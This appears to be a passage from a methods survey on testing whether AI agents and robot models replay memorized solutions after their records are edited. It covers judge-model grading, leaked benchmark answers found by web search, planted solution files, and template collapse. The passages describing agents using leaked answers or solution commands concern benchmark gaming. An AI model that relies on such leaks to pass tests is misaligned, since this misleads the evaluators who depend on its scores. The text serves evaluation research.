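Zhang and Li measured how much a benchmark rewards stale answers when it keeps its original answer key. They compared flip runs that followed the evidence with flip runs that didn't, and calculated how often the run that followed the evidence scored higher, counting ties as half. A good grader should come close to 100%, and random scoring would give 50%. The benchmark's own score gave 11%.

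Many testers use a language model as a judge instead of a fixed scoring rule. The judges in this study received a shortened record of each run, including any statement that evidence was missing. But they also received the original answer key, with no warning that the data might have changed. A Claude judge preferred the run that followed the flip in 12% of comparisons, and a GPT judge did so in 10%.

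The judges improved when the researchers told them that matching the key was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support the answer. The Claude judge then preferred the right run 82% of the time, and its scores were at least as stable after null edits. It still gave some credit to unsupported answers after withdrawal. In one example, three agents said the data contained no samples from deep tooth decay, then answered a question about deep decay from general knowledge. The judge originally gave each of them 7 out of 10, and 3 under the new instructions.

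Updating the answer key may not be enough, because some judges ignore the new key. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the correct answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade strictly by the new key. Half of the answers they graded matched the key, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. With random replacements in a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. With plausible wrong answers, which are closer to a typical edit, it fell from 99.1% to 77.1%. GPT-5 lost only about two points with random answers and one with plausible ones.

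When the judges made mistakes, they mostly rejected answers that matched the new key. This problem almost disappeared when the new key agreed with what the judge had already learned, so that earlier learning is probably the cause. A judge should have less trouble with refunds, because it can't have learned beforehand which order in an invented shop is the most expensive. Even so, a program that compares the final state with the reference answer avoids the problem.

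A strict numerical grader can also fail by giving no credit to an agent that follows the edit but starts from an inaccurate estimate. In one GeneBench-Pro problem, swapping two groups of samples changed the true answer from 2.40 to −2.40. Claude Opus answered 1.87 before the swap and −1.87 after it. Both answers were too far from the truth to pass, so Opus scored zero each time, the same as if it had ignored the swap and answered 1.87 twice.

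Zhang and Li therefore added a score called transform consistency, which measures how often the second answer is the expected transformation of the agent's own first answer. This is the original metamorphic test, P(Tx) = g(P(x)). Across the four problems, the Claude agents met it 53% of the time, while repeated runs on unchanged data agreed only 47% of the time. The agents' inconsistency on these problems therefore seems to come mainly from imprecise analysis. The score does not show whether either answer is accurate.

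## Finding out why the outcome did not change

Suppose the tester marks A103 delivered and the agent still refunds $75 on A102 in repeated runs. The agent may be replaying a stored answer, but other problems could lead to the same refund. It may never have opened the order table, or it may have opened it and not used the new status. It may have preferred something it already knew, or found a web page with the answer to the original task. The edited task may also be too hard for it.

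The tester can separate these causes with logs, which record every tool call and its result, and with a few extra runs.

| Step | What the tester does | Sign of the cause | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the tool results for A103's new status, then forces the agent to open the table | The status is missing, and the forced run refunds A103 | Never opened the changed record |
| 2 | Searches the results for outside pages that contain the old answer, then blocks them | The new run refunds A103 | Found a public copy of the task |
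| 3 | Asks for the answer without the records, then replaces familiar names with invented ones | The agent knows the old answer, but follows the edit once the names are invented | Preferred facts it already knew |
| 4 | Restarts the agent just after it saw the table and tells it that the table is authoritative | The new run refunds A103 | Saw the record and didn't use it |
| 5 | Sets an equally hard task in an unfamiliar shop | The agent fails there too | Could not do the edited task |

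The order of the steps matters because telling the agent to rely on the table would also help if it had trusted a web page or its own knowledge. The tester has to rule out those causes before step 4 can show that the agent overlooked the record. Causes can also combine. For example, an agent that already has an answer has little reason to open the table, so if forcing it to look doesn't change the refund, the tester should continue down the list.

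### Whether the record reached the agent

The tester should check that the tool results contain the new value, because an agent can call the right tool and still not receive the row that changed. *Agents Don't Paginate* (2026) examined logs from coding agents whose tools shortened long responses and offered the rest on request, and found that the agents never asked for it. If A103 is in the part of a long order list that the tool left out, such an agent will not see its new status.

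In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) used logs to separate agents that hadn't read the evidence from agents that had read some of it and still answered wrongly. The questions required facts from several passages. A search returned short extracts, and the agent could then open a passage in full. Among 3,807 wrong answers, only 11% to 13% showed both too little reading and an error after reading relevant evidence, so the two faults mostly occurred separately.

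They then changed the software to reject any answer from an agent that hadn't opened a passage. On one set of 1,000 questions, GPT-5-mini at its lowest reasoning setting had answered 617 without opening a passage and got 22.5% of those right. When it had to read first, it got 37.4% right. Not reading therefore explains some of the errors, but most of the answers were still wrong when the agent had to read.

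Pasting the record into the prompt helps much less than making the agent open it. When Roh and Han supplied the same text without a read action, this recovered less than half of the improvement.

If the agent refunds A103 in the forced run, it can use the table's contents when it has them. It may still have replayed a memorized solution in the earlier runs, because it chose A102 without looking at the table and must have got that answer from somewhere else.

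### Public copies of the task

An agent with web access may find the original task online, along with its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this problem in agents that search the web over many steps before answering. They used six sets of medical questions and looked for three kinds of leak:

- A search result points to the benchmark. They detected these by matching web addresses against known hosting and exam sites.
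- A page contains the question or its source. They measured the longest stretch of text that the page shared with the question.
- A page contains the question and its answer. They had a language model judge whether the page gave the answer away.

Only the last kind consistently helped. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch agent retrieved leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It was right 19% of the time just before finding a leaked answer and 79% just after. The jump is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers counted the agent as wrong whenever it hadn't yet proposed an answer.

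In an output-changing test, a web page containing the original question and answer gives the agent an answer that is now wrong. The tester should search the logs for the original answer as well as the new one. But finding such a page in the logs doesn't show that the agent relied on it. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on medical board exams. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it evidently didn't need most of those pages.

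*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists three things an auditor must show before concluding that a leak inflated a score: the agent could reach the answer, the agent used it, and the grader gave credit for the result. A correct grader gives a stale answer no credit, so diagnosing a stale answer requires only the first two. To test whether the agent used the page containing the answer, the tester can block that page and run the edited task again.

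Turning off web search entirely is a cruder test because it also removes useful information. On MedMCQA, it lowered Tongyi's accuracy from 87% to 72%. Wang and colleagues found that leaks inflated scores by at most about 4%, so most of that drop probably came from losing legitimate help.

### Facts the agent already knew

The tester can find out whether the agent could have answered from memory by asking it for the original answer without giving it any records. A single correct reply might be a lucky guess. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as known only if the model got it right in at least two of three attempts without tools. *Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) asked some questions both with and without a list of options, and kept those to which a model gave the same answer both times.

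An agent can know the old answer without relying on it, so the tester also needs a comparison in which the records contradict nothing the agent knows. Zhang and Li's test with hidden gene names is one example.

*The Table Says Otherwise* measures how often models fail when a table contradicts familiar facts. Its benchmark, ContraTable, has two versions of a football database. One contains real facts. In the other, the researchers reassigned details such as countries' capitals, clubs' stadiums and players' citizenship, but kept the links between tables intact. They wrote 214 questions and asked each one about both versions. Of these, 61 require looking up a single row, 79 joining tables, and 74 reasoning over time, such as finding a player's latest transfer before a given date.

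The table shows the accuracy of GPT-5.4-Mini, in percent.

| Type of question | Real facts | Changed facts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0 |
| Joins | 94.9 | 84.8 | 10.1 |
| Reasoning over time | 77.0 | 58.1 | 18.9 |

The model easily reported a false fact when it only had to read one row, but its accuracy fell when the false fact was part of a longer calculation. The researchers read the models' explanations for answers that had changed and found that these often relied on real-world knowledge instead of the table. A tester who checks only simple lookups could therefore miss the problem.

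The rising gap has more than one possible explanation. GPT-5.4-Mini may have read the tables correctly but rejected their contents, or it may have failed to find the answer in them and answered from memory. It also did worse on the harder questions when the facts were real, which fits the second explanation. An answer from memory would often be correct with real facts but would be wrong with changed ones. The researchers have not yet tested the models without tables or counted how many wrong answers match the original database. Both checks would help to show how many of the errors are stale answers.

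The pattern is also less regular in other models. For Qwen3.5-9B, the gap was 1.6 points on lookups, 20.3 on joins and 10.8 on reasoning over time. Grading errors may also have contributed. GPT-4o graded the answers, and Lee and colleagues found that it often rejects correct answers when the answer key contradicts what it has learned. But the researchers checked its judgments by hand, and GPT-5.4-Mini's perfect score on changed lookups suggests that it graded simple questions well.

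ContraTable also puts all the necessary rows in the prompt, so it tests whether a model uses a table it is given, not whether an agent would find the table.

### When keeping the old answer is sensible

If a database lists Lyon as the capital of France, an assistant has good reason to think the database is wrong. Answering "Paris" serves the user better, and a test that scores this as a stale answer penalises good judgement. This objection applies less to ContraTable, because its prompt restricted the models to the tables provided. It is more serious when the tester presents altered data as real and asks what is true.

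The agent could also give its answer and report the conflict. Sun and colleagues scored this separately by checking whether agents noticed a conflict, tried to resolve it, and told the user about any remaining doubt. Some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicts while working but gave wrong answers without mentioning the conflicts. If an agent keeps the old answer and explains that the record looks wrong, the tester has some evidence that it reasonably distrusted the record. If it says nothing, the tester shouldn't assume distrust was the reason.

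Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested whether agents question a tool's output when they should. They left the source tables correct but altered what a tool returned. In one task, the agent has to name the store with the highest revenue. The table shows that this is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool reports that it is Store A, with the same amount. An agent that trusts the tool answers incorrectly, though it could find the error by checking the original rows.

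Three agent systems running a GPT model attempted 118 such tasks. Their success rates fell from 92–99% with accurate tools to 59–67% with altered ones, a drop of 26–39 points. The alteration reached the agents in only 74–86% of runs, so its effect on those runs was probably larger.

Some agents gave the false answer even after checking. In a further experiment by Tao and Yin, any relevant tool result could be false, including the results of later checks. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent checked and still adopted the false answer. In 78 of these, all the relevant checks had returned altered data, so the agent had no clean evidence to correct it.

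These results count against the idea that agents keep old answers because they are generally careful about bad data. But Tao and Yin's tasks mostly used small invented tables, so the agents had no prior knowledge for the data to contradict. Yang and colleagues tested models that did have prior knowledge by altering web search results, replacing the right answer with a plausible wrong one, such as a former officeholder's name. On average, the 14 models adopted the false answer on 56% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching. For example, all 14 knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II. Four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, gave up correct answers 33% to 40% of the time on a smaller set of questions.

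Models can also distrust their tools. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) looked at mathematics problems that models got wrong while using tools. When a model's own reasoning conflicted with the tool's result, the model sided with its own reasoning more than half the time. A stale answer could therefore come from either trusting or distrusting a tool, so it isn't safe to assume one or the other.

The objection does expose a limit of output-changing tests. An agent that trusted all tool output would pass every one of them but fail many of Tao and Yin's tasks. A tester can cover both cases in the shop with two runs. In the first, every record shows A103 as delivered, so the agent should refund it. In the second, one tool reports A103 as delivered but the order table and tracking page still show it in transit, so a careful agent should check those records and refund A102.

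The simplest way to avoid a conflict with known facts is to use fictional or private records. No agent already knows about an invented shop's deliveries, so it has no factual reason to reject a change to them. The people or things in the question have to be invented too, because a made-up answer about a real person or place still contradicts what the agent knows. When Yang and colleagues altered search results to give a false answer, the models adopted it in 68% of cases if it was plausible, but in only 37% if it was a made-up name or an implausible number. An agent that refuses to name "Teslan Fengrave" as Germany's chancellor may have read the search result carefully and judged it to be false.

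### Records that the agent saw but did not use

*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often don't use helpful information they come across. The researchers added complete solutions to the environments of three benchmarks and counted how often agents saw and used them. The table gives the range across three models.

| Benchmark | Saw the solution | Used it |
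|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (simulated apps) | 91–100% | 0.3–6.3% |

In the first two benchmarks, the solution was a file in the agent's working folder, and an agent counted as seeing it if the file appeared in a command's output. On AppWorld, agents saw only a line of help text describing a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted as using the solution if they ran the command.

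The agents don't seem to have suspected a trap. A language model reviewed the reasoning of two of the three models in runs where the agent saw the solution but didn't use it, and found no case where the agent was suspicious. Usually the agent never mentioned the solution. The agents were also able to use it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution file in 37% of runs. This rose to 53% when a message prompted it to reflect on what it had just seen, and to 95% when the instructions told it to run the file.

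Ignoring a solution file is weaker evidence of replay than ignoring a changed record. An agent can complete the task without the file, and many did. GLM-4.7, for example, solved 62% of the AppWorld tasks while almost never running the solution command. A person might also leave the file alone because it looks like someone else's work or a way of cheating. But an agent can't choose the right refund without knowing which orders have arrived, so it will get the answer wrong if it ignores A103's new status.

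The request also tells the agent to look for delivered orders, while nothing in the benchmark tasks told agents to look for a solution. Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents use their environment to fetch information they expect to need but rarely change their plans because of something unexpected. If so, their result applies better to procedure edits than to selection edits. For example, an agent may reliably check prices and delivery statuses but still overlook a notice that large refunds now need approval.

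### Restarting the agent from the same point

A log can show that A103's new status reached the agent, but not why the agent refunded A102 anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that you can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused the failure or merely happened in the same run. The tester has to restore the agent and its environment to a point partway through the run, change one thing and let the agent continue.

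*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of the whole process. Its agents answered geochemistry questions using a simulator that writes its results to a long report. The agents could also request a second file that showed selected results to more digits. When the report arrived as a file instead of in the tool's reply, three GPT models left it unopened in 42% to 60% of runs. They relied mostly on the files they had requested. In one case, the report gave a pH of 2.751, which was the correct option, but the agent read 2.75065 in its own file, truncated it to 2.750 and chose that option.

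To locate the fault, the researchers asked whether the agent in each run had computed the right value, whether it had seen that value, and whether it had answered with it. They could settle the first question by rerunning all 11,007 of the agents' simulations, because the simulator always gives the same result for the same input. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about as often when the report was in a file (63% of runs) as when it was in the reply (65%). But once it had seen the value, it answered correctly 82% of the time when the report was in a file, compared with 95% when it was in the reply.

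They then stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation on 131 questions and continued from there under both conditions. It answered 71% correctly when the report was in the reply and 62% when it was in a file. Because the simulation was identical in both conditions, the difference had to come from how the agent received the results.

Poor rounding was another possible explanation, so the researchers compared two instructions. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them that the report was authoritative and that they should answer from it raised their accuracy to 99% in the runs where they saw the right value.

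The same comparison works in the shop. The tester restarts the agent just after it has listed the orders. In one continuation, the tester adds a message that the table is current and authoritative, and in another, a message of similar length telling the agent to work carefully. If the agent refunds A103 only after the first message, it probably had the information but did not rely on it.

Restoring a run exactly can take more than reusing its random seed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools failed at random, and used a fixed script in place of a model. Copies of each state, started with the original run's seed, behaved identically to one another. But they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of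 random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences.

The tester therefore needs a control that restarts the agent without changing anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes one for testing whether a different action at some step would have made a failed run succeed. It replaces the action and lets the agent continue, then compares the result with continuations from the same point that repeat the original action.

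### Whether the edited task was too hard

Some agents will still refund A102 after being told that the table is authoritative. The log may show that they read the table correctly but failed at a later step. For example, an agent might select A103, fail to complete its refund form and then refund the next most expensive order, A102, which is the stale answer.

Intermediate results can also help locate the error. If the agent wrote a database query to find the right order, the tester can run that query on the edited table. If the query returns A103, the agent had worked out how to select the right order and went wrong later. If it returns A102, the query may leave out a condition or read the wrong column.

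The most direct test is to run the agent in the second shop described earlier. If it usually fails there too, it probably can't do the edited task. If it usually succeeds there but still refunds A102 in the original shop, a likely explanation is that it is repeating a solution memorized in training.

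## Testing for trajectories learned in training

Developers often train agents on recordings of successful attempts. The usual method is supervised fine-tuning, which makes a model more likely to produce each recorded action when it sees what the recorded agent saw. A tester can inspect old solutions that an agent looks up in an external memory, but a trained model stores them in its parameters, so the tester has to infer them from its behaviour.

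Suppose every recording of the refund task comes from the original shop. "Refund the second order" and "refund the most expensive delivered order" both lead to the recorded clicks, so the recordings give the model no reason to prefer the rule that reads the table. More generally, split the input into a part u that varies between recordings and a part v that always has the same value, v₀. Fine-tuning minimizes

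L = −Σ log π(y | u, v₀)

where y is the recorded action and π(y | u, v₀) is the probability that the model gives it. No other value of v appears in the sum. Two models that behave identically at v₀ therefore get the same loss, even if one of them ignores v completely. Training may still produce the model that reads v, perhaps because of something it learned earlier, but the recordings don't require it.

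To test whether an agent is repeating a trajectory learned in training, the tester edits something that the correct action depends on but that never varied in the recordings. If the recordings covered thousands of order tables but only one refund policy, selection edits will probably reveal little memorization, while a procedure edit may reveal a lot.

### Robots that reach for missing objects

Replay is easy to see in robots, because a tester can watch where the arm goes. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces the arm's movements. Researchers usually compare such models on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects' starting positions differ very slightly. Leading models succeed more than 90% of the time.

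In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made five kinds of edit to these tasks. They ran three models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, 50 times on each task.

| Edit | What changes | What the arm should do | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Colour, texture or size of objects | Much the same as before | Invariance |
| Wording | Instruction, with the same meaning | The same as before | Invariance |
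| Background | Lighting and surroundings | The same as before | Invariance |
| Position | Where the objects start | Reach somewhere else | Output-changing |
| Task | Target object or action | Do something else | Output-changing |

A position edit changes the motion the model should output but not the goal, which is still to put the bottle in the basket. If f(x) is the point where the gripper should close in scene x, and the edit T moves the bottle by a displacement d, then f(Tx) = f(x) + d.

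After the output-changing edits, success rates fell to zero or near zero in most cases. The main exception was π0.5, which still succeeded 38% of the time on one group of tasks after position edits, while the other two models scored 0. When Zhou and colleagues moved objects progressively farther from their usual places, OpenVLA and π0 failed completely beyond 0.2 units, and π0.5 failed completely beyond about 0.4.

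Many of the failures looked like replays of trajectories learned in training. When the researchers put alphabet soup in place of the salad dressing, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing entirely, the arm closed on the air where it usually stood. When they moved an object, the arm reached for the old position. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

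The models often did better on the invariance edits, which Zhou and colleagues call "illusory robustness". The results with random letters explain this, because a model that makes the same motion whatever the instruction will pass every paraphrase test, like the replaying agent in the refund shop. The paper isn't entirely consistent here. Its introduction also reports that small rewordings caused failures, so the models can't always have ignored their instructions.

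The nonsense instruction is also a weaker test than it looks. If a scene appeared in training with only one task, the model can identify the task from the picture alone. The model may also be unable to refuse, since every training recording shows an arm completing a task. It is fairer to ask for a different object or action that did appear in training. The task edits do this, and the models mostly failed those too.

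### How newer robot models score

The gap between the two types of edit was still wide in 2026. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports results for a robot model trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks and run on LIBERO-PRO without further training. The model succeeded 93% of the time when the wording changed and 72% when objects' appearance changed, but only 18% when positions changed and 21% when the task changed. It averaged 51%, compared with 53% for π0.5.

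Those averages don't show how a model performs on each kind of edit. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports an average of 36.0% for π0 over five kinds of edit, and 40.5% with a new training method. Better performance on paraphrases alone could account for that increase. Testers can check this because the official procedure scores each kind of edit separately. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the procedure, which uses 200 attempts per kind in each group of ten tasks.

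*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), by an overlapping team, tests 17 models on a wider range of changes. When the changes were made before the run, average success ranged from 33.9% to 71.2%, compared with 63.8% to 98.5% on the unedited tasks. Some models now perform fairly well when an object is moved. In one group of tasks, success after this change ranged from 1.7% for OpenVLA to 73.3% for π0.5 and MolmoAct2. The result for π0.5 isn't comparable with its earlier 38%, because the new test uses only two tasks from that group.

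### Replay or unfamiliarity

A robot that has only seen the bottle in one place might fail when the bottle is moved, even if it isn't replaying a learned trajectory. The new image may be so unlike its training data that it produces a poor motion. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* acknowledges that grasping at absent objects, ignoring nonsense instructions and reaching for old positions "do not by themselves establish memorization as the underlying failure mechanism".

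Language agents raise the same problem. ALFWorld is a text simulation of a household in which an agent types commands such as "take mug 1 from desk 1". In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) changed the wording of the valid commands, so the agent had to type different commands to complete the same household task. They updated the simulator, the instructions and the worked examples to match, so the agent could find the new wording in its prompt.

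The table shows success rates in percent. AgentGym and Agent-FLAN were trained on ALFWorld, and AgentRefine was trained on other, synthetic environments. In the last column, an untuned model makes five attempts and AgentRM, a separate model that scores attempts, picks one.

| Change to the commands | AgentGym | Agent-FLAN | AgentRefine | Untuned model with AgentRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 67.2 | 44.8 | 54.5 |
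| "clean, heat or cool X with Y" becomes "using Y" | 29.1 | 21.6 | 50.0 | 54.5 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 49.2 | 51.4 | 51.5 | 53.0 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 32.8 | 27.6 | 54.5 | 48.5 |
| "mug 1" becomes "mug1" | 38.8 | 52.2 | 45.5 | 49.3 |

Xia and colleagues report that success fell by 25.6 points for AgentGym and 30.3 for Agent-FLAN. They compared the original score with an average that includes the original score itself and a fifth "perturbation", which was a version of each agent retrained without ALFWorld data. Across the four actual edits, the average drops were slightly smaller, at 24.4 and 29.0 points.

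The other two systems did about as well with the new commands as with the old ones, so the new commands weren't inherently harder. Something about training on ALFWorld made the first two agents fragile. Xia and colleagues suggest that the agents had memorized which commands go with which situations. That is plausible, but success rates don't show whether the agents kept typing old commands such as "go to" or were confused by the new wording. Counting how many of the failed commands were old ones would show which happened.

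In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models on a game in which the player combines the values of four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, models that had only supervised fine-tuning did well under the training rule and poorly under the new one, while reinforcement learning helped models adapt.

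Suppose the cards are a jack, a 6, a 5 and a 3. If jacks count as 10, then 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 = 24. If jacks count as 5, that sum is 19, and a correct answer is (5 + 5) × 3 − 6. An agent that still answers 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 has given a stale answer.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated this experiment with smaller models. To count stale answers, they added what they call a fake environment, where the prompt gives the new rule but the grader applies the old one. They did the same with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Their models had learned to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the new rules renamed the moves, for example as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

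The table gives success rates in percent for models that had learned from answers alone, without worked reasoning.

| Model and game | Training rule | New rule | New rule in the prompt, graded by the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Sokoban | 92 | 0 | 90 |
| Qwen, Sokoban | 98 | 0 | 93 |
| Llama, cards | 71 | 0 | 68 |
| Qwen, cards | 61 | 23–25 | 1 |

In the first three rows, the models performed almost as well as before, but they followed the old rule. Unfamiliarity can't explain this, because a confused model would not keep solving the old game correctly. The models still read each new puzzle or hand of cards, so they weren't repeating fixed answers. They had memorized the rule, which never varied in training, and ignored prompts that changed it. A model makes a similar mistake when it applies an old method to a hard edit in MATH-Perturb.

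In the last row, by contrast, Qwen's success rate on the card game fell by more than half. Qwen almost never gave an answer that was right under the old rule, so its failures need another explanation.

Lin and colleagues then varied the rule during training and stated it in each prompt. The stale answers disappeared, and Llama solved 64% to 72% of hands in which face cards counted as 5 or 7, but only 10% when they counted as 12. Llama had never trained on numbers above 10, so the low score seems to be due simply to an unfamiliar number.

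### Which observations decide

The most useful evidence is which error the agent makes. If it is replaying a memorized solution, it should give the answer that was correct before the change more often than chance would produce. If it is only unfamiliar with the new state, its errors should be mixed.

A null edit that looks as strange as the outcome-changing edit can also help. Suppose the agent still refunds the right order when every product in the refund shop has an invented name, but fails when a short notice changes the policy. Strangeness alone is then unlikely to explain the failure. The robot results loosely fit this pattern, since changing wording and appearance hurt performance far less than changing positions. But nobody has shown that a bottle in a new colour is as unfamiliar to a robot as a bottle in a new place.

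The same edit can be tested on an agent with no training on the task, as in the ALFWorld table. A robotics example is CaP-Agent0, which controls a robot by writing code and has no training on demonstrations. *VLCP* (Naouali, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of about 18% to 22% for it on LIBERO-PRO. CaP-Agent0 has no recorded motions to repeat, so its low score must have other causes. A low score on LIBERO-PRO is therefore weak evidence of memorization unless someone also checks where the arm went.

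For the original LIBERO-PRO models, where the arm goes suggests replay. Reaching for a bottle's old position is a specific error, made when a correct motion was available. The grasp at empty air is less informative because no correct motion was possible. But Zhou and colleagues describe these errors only through examples. A stronger test would report the share of failed attempts in which the gripper closed near the old position, the robotic equivalent of a stale-answer rate.

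Experiments on newer models are evidence against the simplest kind of replay, in which the arm runs through a recorded sequence without using its camera. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* compared runs with live camera images to runs in which the image froze partway through. When an object moved during the run, OpenVLA-OFT, an improved version of OpenVLA, succeeded 5.4% of the time with live images and never with frozen ones. When nothing moved, live images raised the success rate by about 51 percentage points, a figure inferred from the reported difference between the gains in the two conditions. A robot that wasn't using its camera would have done equally well with frozen images. The model evidently uses its camera to follow a familiar course but can rarely use it to find a new one. Part of the drop in success may come from the frozen image itself, which no longer matches the arm's position.

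The same researchers also tested actual replay by making the robot, after a disturbance, repeat actions recorded in an undisturbed run. Across five models, average success was 17 to 41 points lower with replay than when the models kept controlling the robot, so the models were doing something better than repeating a recording.

Some models clearly do read their instructions. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 22 kinds of disturbance, none of which changes the goal or the success check. When the instruction included mildly distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA kept less than 2% of their normal success. Both models failed this invariance test, but their failures rule out the idea that they ignore what the instruction says.

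If a model improves after retraining on more varied data, that doesn't show whether it had been replaying old motions or struggling with unfamiliar scenes, because more variety should help in either case. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* trained π0.5 further on varied versions of eight tasks, with ten recordings per task, and then tested it on other tasks. Its average success on five types of change rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. Most of the gain came from learning to get around obstacles, where success rose from 19.8% to 96.3%. When the target object moved, success rose only from 61.9% to 68.8%.

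### Whether reinforcement learning prevents replay

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from the scores of its own attempts instead of copying recordings. Chu and colleagues concluded that this helps it generalize, while supervised fine-tuning makes it memorize. If that were always true, a tester could guess from an agent's training method whether it was likely to replay a memorized solution.

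Later work suggests that the training data matter at least as much as the training method. When Lin and colleagues combined varied rules with worked reasoning in the training data, supervised models solved 93% of hands in which face cards counted as 5 or 7. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved 80% to 87%. The Llama model trained with reinforcement learning solved 43% of Sokoban puzzles with the original move names and 10% to 28% with new ones. These results cover two games and two fairly small models.

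*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) likewise argues that Chu and colleagues' conclusion depended on their training conditions, which did not include long worked reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods more evenly by giving both the same total number of sampled attempts. Supervised fine-tuning then generalized as well as reinforcement learning, and did better when the researchers also mixed training data from several sources.

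Fixed behaviour can also develop during reinforcement learning. Many agents write out their reasoning before each action. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) found in *RAGEN-2* that this reasoning can gradually stop depending on the situation, which they call template collapse. In the refund shop, an agent might write "I should compare the options carefully and pick the one that meets the request" before every refund. The wording might vary, but the text would fit any table of orders.

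Developers often monitor training by measuring entropy, which here means how varied the model's text is. Varied boilerplate has high entropy, so the measure misses the problem. Wang and colleagues separate two sources of variety with a standard identity:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

X is the situation and Z is the reasoning. H(Z) is the total variety of the reasoning, and H(Z | X) is the variety that remains when the situation stays the same. I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the situation. In template collapse, I(X; Z) falls towards zero while H(Z | X) stays high.

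### Matching reasoning to its source

Mutual information is hard to calculate for long texts, so Wang and colleagues use a matching test. With 64 situations, it works like this:

1. Have the agent write several pieces of reasoning for each situation.
2. For each piece, calculate how likely the model would have been to write it in each of the 64 situations.
3. Count a match if the true source gives the highest likelihood.

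If the reasoning contains nothing specific to its situation, the test will find the source only by chance, 1 time in 64 (1.56%). With eight situations, that rate would be 12.5%.

When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, the matching score fell well before the agent's success rate did, while entropy stayed high. Across training runs, the best version of their measure was only a moderate guide to success, with a correlation of 0.39. It was still a better guide than entropy, whose correlations with success ranged from −0.11 to −0.14.

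Wang and colleagues trace the collapse to tasks on which all of the agent's attempts get similar scores. The training method compares each attempt with the average for the same task, so identical scores provide no training signal. Other parts of the update still apply. One keeps the model close to its starting version and another encourages varied text, and both act the same way in every situation. Wang and colleagues prove that the task-dependent part of the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the scores. When the scores barely differ, the other parts dominate and reduce the differences in what the agent writes from one situation to another.

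Their remedy is to train mainly on the tasks where scores vary most. On Sokoban, this raised the best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9%, and the average gain over four tasks was 6.9 points. To check their explanation, they trained separate models on different quarters of the Sokoban tasks. Training on the quarter with the most varied scores gave 21.1% success, compared with 11.0% for the least varied quarter.

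The matching test can detect a loss of attention to the environment while the outcomes are still correct, and it doesn't require an edited state. A tester who has an edited state could adapt the test to pairs of original and edited order tables. For each piece of reasoning, the tester would calculate whether the model was more likely to write it after seeing the original table or the edited one. Chance accuracy would be 1 in 2. If an agent refunds A102 both times and its reasoning matches the right table only half the time, the new delivery status probably had little effect on what it wrote.

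This requires access to the model's probabilities, which outside testers often lack. The scores can also mislead because they leave out the text of the action itself. An agent may copy out the new table, which makes its reasoning easy to match, and then refund the old order. Another may write boilerplate reasoning but choose correctly. At later steps, the model's input includes its own earlier reasoning, which could make matching easier for reasons unrelated to the environment.

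In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained on only the best and worst attempts at each task. Success on Sokoban rose from 12.9% to 16.8%, but their estimate of how much the reasoning depended on the situation fell from 0.83 to 0.20, so a tester who relied on that estimate would have rejected the more successful agent.

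## Testing agents that reuse stored experience

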